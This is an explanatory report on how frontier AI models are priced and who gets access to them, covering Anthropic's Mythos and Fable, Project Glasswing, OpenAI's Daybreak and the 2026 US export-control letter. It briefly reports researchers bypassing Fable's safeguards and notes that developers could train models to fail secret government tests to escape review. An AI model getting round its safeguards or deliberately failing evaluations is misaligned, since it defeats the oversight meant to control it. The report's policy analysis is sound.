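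Taboga argues that the weights are only one part of the service most customers buy. Customers also want reliable computers, tools that fit into their work, and a supplier they can sue. A company that has connected a coding assistant to all its software will not switch suppliers for a small discount, but it may for a large one. The start-up Lindy, for example, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

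Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, thinks the market is heading towards commodity infrastructure. Several companies make frontier models with mostly the same science and data, and none yet has the lock-in that a popular operating system gets by attracting both users and programmers. Today's high prices depend on a shortage of computers, which a trillion dollars of construction should ease. Evans compares this with mobile data, where traffic grew enormously but companies other than the network operators captured most of the value. He admits that such analogies can't be used to predict the outcome, and gives chipmaking as a counterexample. Making the most advanced chips became so expensive that TSMC now has the field nearly to itself and earns good margins.

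Whether models are priced like commodities currently depends on the task. The market for routine work is close to a commodity market because many models are good enough and buyers switch to cheaper ones. At the frontier, a few sellers offer different products and watch one another's prices. When Anthropic cut Fable to $8 and $40 in November, Dawn.fi's *Claude Fable 5.2 julkaistiin* (2026) interpreted the cut as a response to OpenAI, since it made Fable cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Sellers can compete this way and still have large margins, and airlines with a few rivals on a route compete similarly. Restricted models are the least like commodities, since a buyer whom Anthropic turns away cannot get Mythos by offering more money.

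### Where governments affect the price

No government appears to set the price of a frontier model. The American directive of June 2026 stopped Anthropic from selling Fable and Mythos for a time, but when Fable came back it cost the same $10 and $50 as before. Governments do affect prices through purchases and subsidies, and by taking a share of what developers pay for chips.

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for American federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply agencies with ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google asked 47 cents per agency. No law required these prices, and the companies presumably expected to earn the money back, since an agency that has built its work around a product for a year will find it expensive to switch.

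Taboga describes how China subsidises buyers with vouchers that reduce what eligible firms pay for computing power and model services. Sellers remain free to set their own prices. Taboga also warns against treating every low Chinese price as evidence of a subsidy, because better engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices.

The US government's clearest intervention concerned chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. If Nvidia raises its prices to cover this charge rather than accepting less, running a model in China becomes more expensive.

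The legal objection is that the deal looks like a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to charge exporters for services such as harbour maintenance only when the fee roughly matches the service, and a percentage of revenue does not. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars fees for processing licence applications. Nvidia agreed to pay because it could not sell without a licence, which weakens any defence that the payment was voluntary. In January 2026 the administration turned the 25% charge into a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to customers abroad. A tariff on imports avoids the wording of the constitutional ban, though critics can still argue that it really targets exports. Nvidia was the company best placed to sue, but it wanted the Chinese sales and had little reason to challenge the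 terms.

### Utility regulation and windfall profits

Some people want the state to do more. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed applying parts of utility law to AI, including a duty to serve customers on equal terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared the company to an electricity utility, and in most places regulators limit what such utilities may charge.

Full price regulation would treat the developer of a model like a utility. A regulator usually lets a utility collect its running costs, the yearly loss in value of its equipment, and a fair return on the money it has invested. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $500 million a year to run, and the regulator allows a 10% return. If the model lasts one year, the developer may collect $1.6 billion in that year. If it lasts two, the developer may collect $1.1 billion in the first year. A regulator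 can estimate the life of a power station fairly well, but it would have to guess the life of a model, and its hearings might not finish before the next model came out.

The main objection to regulating frontier developers like utilities is that they are not natural monopolies. A town needs only one set of power lines, so customers cannot switch to a competitor's, but several companies sell frontier models and have been cutting their prices. Regulation might even protect these companies from new competitors. The case for regulation would be much stronger if the cost of training left only one or two developers, as happened with advanced chips. Even then, a strict duty to serve everyone would conflict with restricted release, because Anthropic's control over Mythos depends on being able to refuse customers.

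A windfall clause deals with a developer's profits rather than its prices. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 University of Oxford report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI developers promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits, such as those above 1% of world economic output. A company might agree because the promise costs almost nothing to make while such profits are unlikely. That threshold is now over a trillion dollars a year. Anthropic's operating profit was close to $1 billion in its best reported quarter, and at that annual rate it would have to grow about 250-fold to reach the threshold.

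The main objection is that the clause may be hard to enforce. A company would owe money only once it had become richer than any in history, and by then it might be more powerful than the courts or governments that would have to make it pay. It might also move its profits to a subsidiary that had never signed. A tax doesn't depend on a promise, but only the developer's own government can easily collect it, and other countries might receive none of the money.

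## Access decided by the developer

Being able to pay isn't enough to get access to Mythos, so Anthropic has to choose its customers some other way. Developers have been controlling access to their models since 2019. At first they did little more than delay a release, but two of them now run something like a licensing office.

### Ways of turning people away

The cheapest way for a developer to control access is by contract. Customers accept terms of use that forbid, say, fraud or attacks on computers, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks them, but only after the first offence. An identity check happens before the customer gets access, and it also makes it harder for a banned customer to return. But the fraudulent accounts described in Anthropic's complaint about distillation suggest that ordinary sign-up checks don't stop an organised buyer.

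A company can also block whole countries, using customers' internet addresses, payment cards or registered offices to tell where they are. Customers may get round this with a borrowed address or a reseller. In a staged release, the company starts with a few users or a weaker version and widens access as it learns what people do with the model. In a trusted-access programme, applicants must prove who they are and what work they do.

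*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to biology models, borrows from banks' anti-money-laundering rules. A company that only checks identities will miss a verified customer who later misuses the model, and if it only monitors use, it may see the misuse without knowing who is responsible. The proposal therefore combines identity checks with monitoring, and relies on universities and research institutes to vouch for their own staff. This is efficient, but it leaves out people who have no institution.

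### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. About six months after the announcement, before the full model was out, two graduate students at Brown University released a copy of similar size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Some researchers accused OpenAI of using safety concerns to get publicity.

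OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private, though it licensed the model to Microsoft in 2020. Everyone else had to join a waiting list for access, and OpenAI reviewed their products before launch. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, named this approach "structured access". The developer lets people use a system at arm's length, and controls both what they do with it and how far they can alter or reproduce it. People can then use the system for safe purposes but not dangerous ones. As long as the developer keeps the weights, it also decides which uses are safe.

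### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It admitted more than 40 other organisations because they build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. Others lobbied the company for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

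Anthropic expected the partners to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source, protect devices on their networks, and stage attacks on their own systems. The partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The model had already found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. The model had also found a flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

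Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. That day, after working with the US government for several weeks, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The White House had objected to an expansion. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The criterion was clearer this time, namely that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements.

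ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, although the European Commission confirmed an invitation to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also names NATO, citing the Financial Times. The group now had about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

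In August the company tried a different way of reaching the rest. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the worst risks arise when a user can prompt the model directly. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't prompt Mythos to write an attack. This stricter form of structured access seems a good idea, but a customer might still upload open-source code that her intended victim also runs. A list of flaws in that code would help her even if she had to write the attack herself.

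### The programmes open in December 2026

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Work it allows | What applicants must show | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
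| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Also a record of such work, and stricter security | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Also authority to test them, and a need that the tier below can't meet | 25 | None |

The details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, but a bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription may now get the successor to the model that about fifty organisations had in April. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and a few other uses. Members may use the model only for their own security unless Anthropic approves each service they want to sell. Customers of such a service may not prompt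 the model.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the scheme Daybreak. Members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals on several OpenAI models. Daybreak Red, for approved organisations, adds specialised cyber models and permits break-in tests. Individuals need a physical security key even for Blue.

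The two companies differ most in what they give the lower tier. Anthropic offers that tier its most capable model with adjusted filters. OpenAI had planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities through Blue, but in late November Blue members still had Astra only with its standard safeguards. Only Red members got fewer refusals. A freelance researcher who wants the strongest model is therefore better off applying to Anthropic.

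Biologists have had to wait longer for access. Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* told researchers to use the weaker Opus models while the company built an access programme with the US government. That programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is separate from the cyber scheme and now takes applications for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. A company can check these things much more easily than what somebody will do with a virus. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards hinder some useful research.

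### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country where it does not sell Claude. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, the Singapore firm can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

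The company argued that China can legally compel such firms to share data and help its intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also feared that the firms would use Claude for military purposes or distil it. American law did not generally forbid the sales. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which was probably a few per cent of Anthropic's annualised sales at the time.

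Any company may choose its customers, but Anthropic chose by the nationality of their owners, partly because of the military balance between two states. That can fairly be called foreign policy. It also diverged from the government's policy within weeks. In late September the US Commerce Department applied a similar 50% test to firms owned by companies on its trade blacklist, but in November it suspended that rule for a year as part of a truce with China, while Anthropic kept its ban.

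It is unclear whether the ban worked. Five months later, Anthropic made accusations of industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts. An ownership test blocks buyers who are honest about their owners, but it mainly makes access harder for the rest, who have to find false names and intermediaries.

### The case for a private gatekeeper

A developer usually knows first what its model can do. By early April 2026, Anthropic had spent weeks watching Mythos Preview find software flaws, and few people outside the company had used it. This advantage didn't last, because AISI published its own tests the same month. A developer can also know its model well without knowing who needs it. A health ministry, for example, probably knows better than Anthropic which hospital software is fragile.

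Developers can also act quickly. A company can change a filter in an afternoon and immediately cut off a customer who misbehaves. In early June, by contrast, a presidential order on reviewing models before sale was on hold because White House officials disagreed about it, ETV Bharat reported. If Anthropic had waited for a public procedure in April, it would have had to withhold the model from everyone or release it to everyone.

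Security researchers have had a version of this argument since the 1990s. Some favour full disclosure, publishing flaws or attack tools so that companies have to respond. Others tell the affected company privately and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) describe the tension between these traditions in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They think that if a tool helps attackers much more than defenders, the principle of doing no harm requires its makers to withhold it, even though this conflicts with the hacker ethos of openness. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the April restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

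Glasswing resembles private disclosure, with the partners as the company that gets the early warning. But a private warning about a flaw ends when the fix is released, whereas a model keeps finding new flaws, so the arrangement has no clear point at which the partners' privileged access should end. The warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much good the head start did.

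### What the critics object to

When a state agency refuses a water company a licence, the company can usually demand reasons and go to court. It has much less recourse when a developer refuses it access. In August OpenAI told Daybreak applicants that it allowed no retries or appeals, and that its support staff could not override or explain a refusal. It had also found a fault in its verification process and removed some individuals' access. It apologised and asked them to apply again, without guaranteeing them access. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, but it may narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

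Anthropic has responded partly by publishing its requirements, and the October rules are much more specific than anything it announced in April. There is also a reason to keep the members secret, since attackers could use a list of organisations with Mythos accounts to choose whose accounts to steal. The company suggested at the start that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually run such projects, but Anthropic runs the verification programme itself, with help from the US government on the top tier.

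Another complaint is that the first places in Glasswing went to some of the largest companies in the world. There is a good reason to include organizations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because a flaw in their software endangers everyone who uses it and a fix protects them all. The case is weaker for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security. They may protect many customers, but early access also gives them an advantage over smaller competitors. Axios described the developers as "kingmakers" for this reason. The October rules admit small testing firms, but a firm without an accreditation or a public credit for finding a flaw needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a greater obstacle for new firms than for established ones.

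Developers also compete with some of the companies that seek access to their models. When Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security in August, Claude Security customers could use it the same day, while other security companies' products were to get it "soon". Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a laboratory and intends to start drug programmes, so a drug company that applies for access to Mythos is applying to a possible rival. Anthropic says it will work on diseases that drug companies don't find profitable, and that the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. If so, the conflict is small at present.

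Critics doubt that safety was the real reason for restricting access. Some accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger for attention, and the company announced its plans to go public the day before it expanded Glasswing. It was also short of computing power, and a company that can't serve a model to everyone looks better if it cites safety. Axios pointed out that selective access lets developers keep dangerous skills from the public and still make money from them. The developers reply that they are widening access as fast as their safeguards allow. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, notes that OpenAI limited a cyber model of its own to verified defenders in April, after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos. This gives the developers some support, though a rival might copy a restriction either because it is prudent or because it helps sales.

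### Telling the motives apart

A company that is short of chips has reason to limit every kind of use, as Anthropic did when it moved Fable to metered credits in July, while a company that fears misuse should limit only dangerous subjects. Since June, Anthropic has restricted Mythos by subject. Fable has the same weights and price as Mythos, and a long coding job ties up chips just as a long hacking job does, so a shortage can't explain why Fable refuses to write attacks.

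Between April and June, however, Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, for harmless uses such as poetry as well as for hacking. Either unfinished safeguards or a shortage of chips could explain this, and the timing of the release might show which. The release should have followed the completion of the filters if safeguards were holding it up, or the arrival of new capacity if chips were. Anthropic's internal records would show which it followed. The public record is awkward for the company, because on 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, and on 9 June it released Fable.

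The most charitable reading is that Anthropic had been looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but settled for cruder filters. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Axios that Fable's safeguards were deliberately conservative and would block some legitimate security work. This reading is plausible, but it also means that Anthropic could perhaps have released the model with crude filters earlier.

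A marketing motive is hard to detect, because a true warning can sell a product as well as an exaggerated one. AISI's results count against the idea that Anthropic made the danger up, but they don't show why it publicised the danger as it did. Restrictions that cost the company money are better evidence of sincerity. By that standard, the ban on Chinese-controlled customers counts for more than Glasswing, which introduced the model to some of the world's biggest software buyers.

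To test for favouritism, the developers could publish how many organisations applied and how many were given access, by size and by whether they compete with them. An auditor could also compare pairs of applicants with the same certificates, where only one is a competitor, to see which waits longer for an answer.

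## Access decided by the state

A developer can refuse customers, but it can't lawfully serve anyone its government has barred. In June 2026 the US government used export law to decide who could use Anthropic's newest models. Congress wrote that law mainly for things that cross borders, and it is doubtful that the law covers a service that answers questions.

### How export licensing works

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, enforces the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. Most items can go to most countries without a licence. For the rest, the exporter has to tell BIS what the item is, who will receive it and what they will use it for, and wait for an answer.

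US export controls cover more than shipments out of the United States. They also cover re-exports, such as when a German buyer sends an American product on to Egypt, and in-country transfers, such as when she passes it to another company in Germany. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to her country. An engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has exported the design to China, and he has broken the law if he had no licence.

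The rule makes sense for know-how, because a person who has learnt a design can take that knowledge home. It fits AI less well, because a foreigner who asks a model to fix her spreadsheet learns nothing about how to build the model.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which was mainly about chips, also created export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that number. A developer would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule did not cover published weights.

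In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule restricted the export of model weights but not the use of models, so a customer in Brazil could still have paid to use a model whose weights nobody could send there without a licence.

### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026 the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for Mythos. No published procedure existed for settling such a dispute, and officials were already arguing about whether to create one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* describes an early draft that would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one under which the government would have requested 90 days of early access. President Trump abandoned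 the 90-day version in May. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government requests 30 days. Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing the same day.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it, and then choose the first outside users together with officials.

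The 30 days are counted back from the release to those "trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. If a company planned to release a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, officials could have it from 2 August, two months before the public.

Participation is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or permitting for new models. But a company that takes part gives officials a say in who gets the model first, and the order has no criteria for choosing partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told a reporter that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration.

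The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, known as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop its members from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which repairs are most urgent. It therefore deals with the repair bottleneck that Anthropic complained about in June. The clearinghouse doesn't control who may use a model, but the order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

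### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, without making a public rule. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by NewsTimes. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026).

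Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. As a result, an order about foreigners also cut off Americans' access to Fable. This will tend to happen whenever a state applies nationality rules at short notice to a service that people join with an email address.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried this on weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

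The administration and Anthropic disagree about how they got to this point. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

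### From Annex A to general release

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main provision, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable remained unavailable.

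For four days, the government ran its own version of a trusted-access programme. It had first excluded people by nationality, a category already used in export law, and then began approving organisations by name. Oddly, Fable, the version with safeguards, was unavailable to everyone, while selected organisations could use the same model without some of those safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted the recipients more than the filters.

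Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had also promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models.

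The last promise probably matters most, because it gave the government a say in the release of later models in return for lifting a control on two. After 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, should get Mythos back. The order of 2 June was not supposed to require government approval, but Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports.

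### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and promised a general release as soon as possible. The government consented on 8 July, according to press reports quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

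It is not entirely clear how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls them "government-approved", and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted them. OpenAI kept the decision if it was only informing the government, but not if it waited for a reply. In practice the difference may be small, because OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its newest products and was unlikely to keep a partner that officials objected to.

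OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that it already had, and that the voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval. That judgement rested on two cases in one month, and one was a request that OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the two companies with the strongest models for hacking had both ended up asking for permission.

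### The framework nobody outside may read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that an official said on 3 August it was final. But Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) found that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished, and there is no sign that the White House has published it since.

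The tests should stay secret because developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail them and so escape review, and an attacker could learn which skills the government fears most. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests roughly this approach, with classified attack tests and a public threshold of computing power or capability, so that a developer at least knows whether officials will review its model.

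Keeping the framework secret also helps the companies that have already seen it. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that only the big companies had read it and that most open-source developers had not been included in the preview. A large developer can plan a release around rules it has read, but a small one may not learn the rules until an official calls.

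It is also uncertain who would do the testing. The Commerce Department has a small testing centre, which examined Fable's safeguards in June and agreed with Anthropic that they were very strong. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials say that the government recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money, while others fear pressure to change its findings. With both the rules and the results secret, an outsider could not tell which had happened.

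### Whether export law covers a model

Lutnick's letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. A section of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026) raise doubts about nearly every step in the argument that these powers authorise the letter.

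Both powers apply to items, so the government first has to show that a model is one. A file of weights seems to qualify, because somebody can send it and the 2025 rule treated it as technology. But Lutnick controlled the "models" without saying that he meant the file, and the Mayer Brown lawyers think this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. In export law, technology is information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name any such item. Better drafting could probably fix this.

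It is harder to show that answering a request is an export. If the item is the file of weights, it stayed on the seller's computers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export as long as the foreigner gets neither the program's source code nor controlled technology. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would be of little need if BIS already had that power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) makes much the same objection, that Lutnick stretched rules about transfers to cover mere use.

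The government can reply, in part, that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. If Mythos writes a working attack for someone in another country, a human expert might have needed a licence to send her the same thing. The Commerce Department's control list already includes some software and know-how for breaking into computers, with exemptions for people who report flaws. But this argument treats only the dangerous answers as exports. It would support requiring a licence for attack code, and perhaps for accounts without cyber filters, but hardly for ordinary uses such as helping a Canadian with a cover letter. The argument is stronger for Anthropic's foreign engineers, at least those who can see the source code or the weights, because ordinary deemed-export law was made for people like them.

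The worldwide scope of Lutnick's letter is a further difficulty. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, which the Mayer Brown lawyers call unprecedented. Officials could reply that a user in Toronto can forward a model's answer to Beijing within a second, and that buyers can easily hide where they are, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation show. That is a fair point about the risk, but it doesn't establish that the regulation lets BIS address it this way.

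Free speech protections might limit the government even where export law supports it. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than the source code in *Bernstein*, the encryption case, but the June letter cut customers off from text generated by a model. People use that text to write articles, programs and legal briefs, which are speech even if a machine helped. The government would argue that it was restricting what a tool can do, regardless of the opinions people express with it, and courts are usually more lenient with such rules.

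A licensing scheme for speech can be lawful if it has the right safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and quick access to a judge. Lutnick's first letter had no deadline or criteria and applied "until further notice". A court might therefore accept a properly designed system for reviewing models before release and still reject this one.

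Finally, it isn't clear that a letter can replace a rule. BIS often uses is-informed letters, which are quick and bind only the company that receives them, and it sent some to Nvidia in 2025 about chips for China. But the statute that grants the emerging-technology power requires consultation between agencies and public notice. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had met those requirements. Their twelve questions, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), also covered whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard and who could restore access.

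The government could have taken a more public route that would have been nearly as fast. The Mayer Brown lawyers mention a holding category, 0Y521, in which BIS can publish a control on something that isn't yet on its list. Every developer could then have read what kind of model worried the government.

The courts may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly by arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so this is one of the few claims available. But Lutnick lifted the controls eighteen days after imposing them, and judges usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect unless they think it will happen again. Anthropic had the best case but chose to negotiate. A company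 in that position can get its product back in weeks by making promises, while a lawsuit might take years.

The order of 2 June doesn't help the challengers much either. Its disclaimer applies only to the section that contains it, the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, and Lutnick used a different statute. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless sees a "stark contradiction" between the disclaimer and the letter. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system without plausible backing from Congress. A repurposed export power is the closest the administration has come to finding such backing.

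### Speed, secrecy and their price

The strongest argument for the letter is its speed. A public rule takes months, and Fable was already on sale to a huge number of people. If the bypass had opened up Mythos's full abilities, each day of delay would have given attackers answers that nobody could take back. The government may also have known things Anthropic did not. For instance, an intelligence agency might have seen a foreign service trying the bypass, and it could hardly have published that without revealing how it knew. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the worry about military intelligence has some basis in the public record, and even the Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate.

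Anthropic's finding about weaker models also doesn't quite settle the matter, because it shows only that this bypass was harmless. Officials may have reasoned that people who had found one bypass in three days would soon find a more serious one, and that sales should stop before then.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to what followed. An emergency explains why officials gave no hearing on the Friday evening, but not why they still hadn't published criteria two weeks later. Secret evidence is a poor excuse for not answering Congress, because the four House members had offered to meet in a classified setting. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials are withholding the evidence because it is secret or because it is weak. This uncertainty matters more because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models.

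The stop also hurt security by taking Mythos away, for two weeks or more, from defenders, including American ones, who had been using it to find and repair flaws. Meanwhile, an attacker who wanted to do only what the Amazon researchers had done could have downloaded a Chinese model. On the evidence Anthropic has published, the letter denied adversaries very little, though we can't rule out that the secret evidence was worse.

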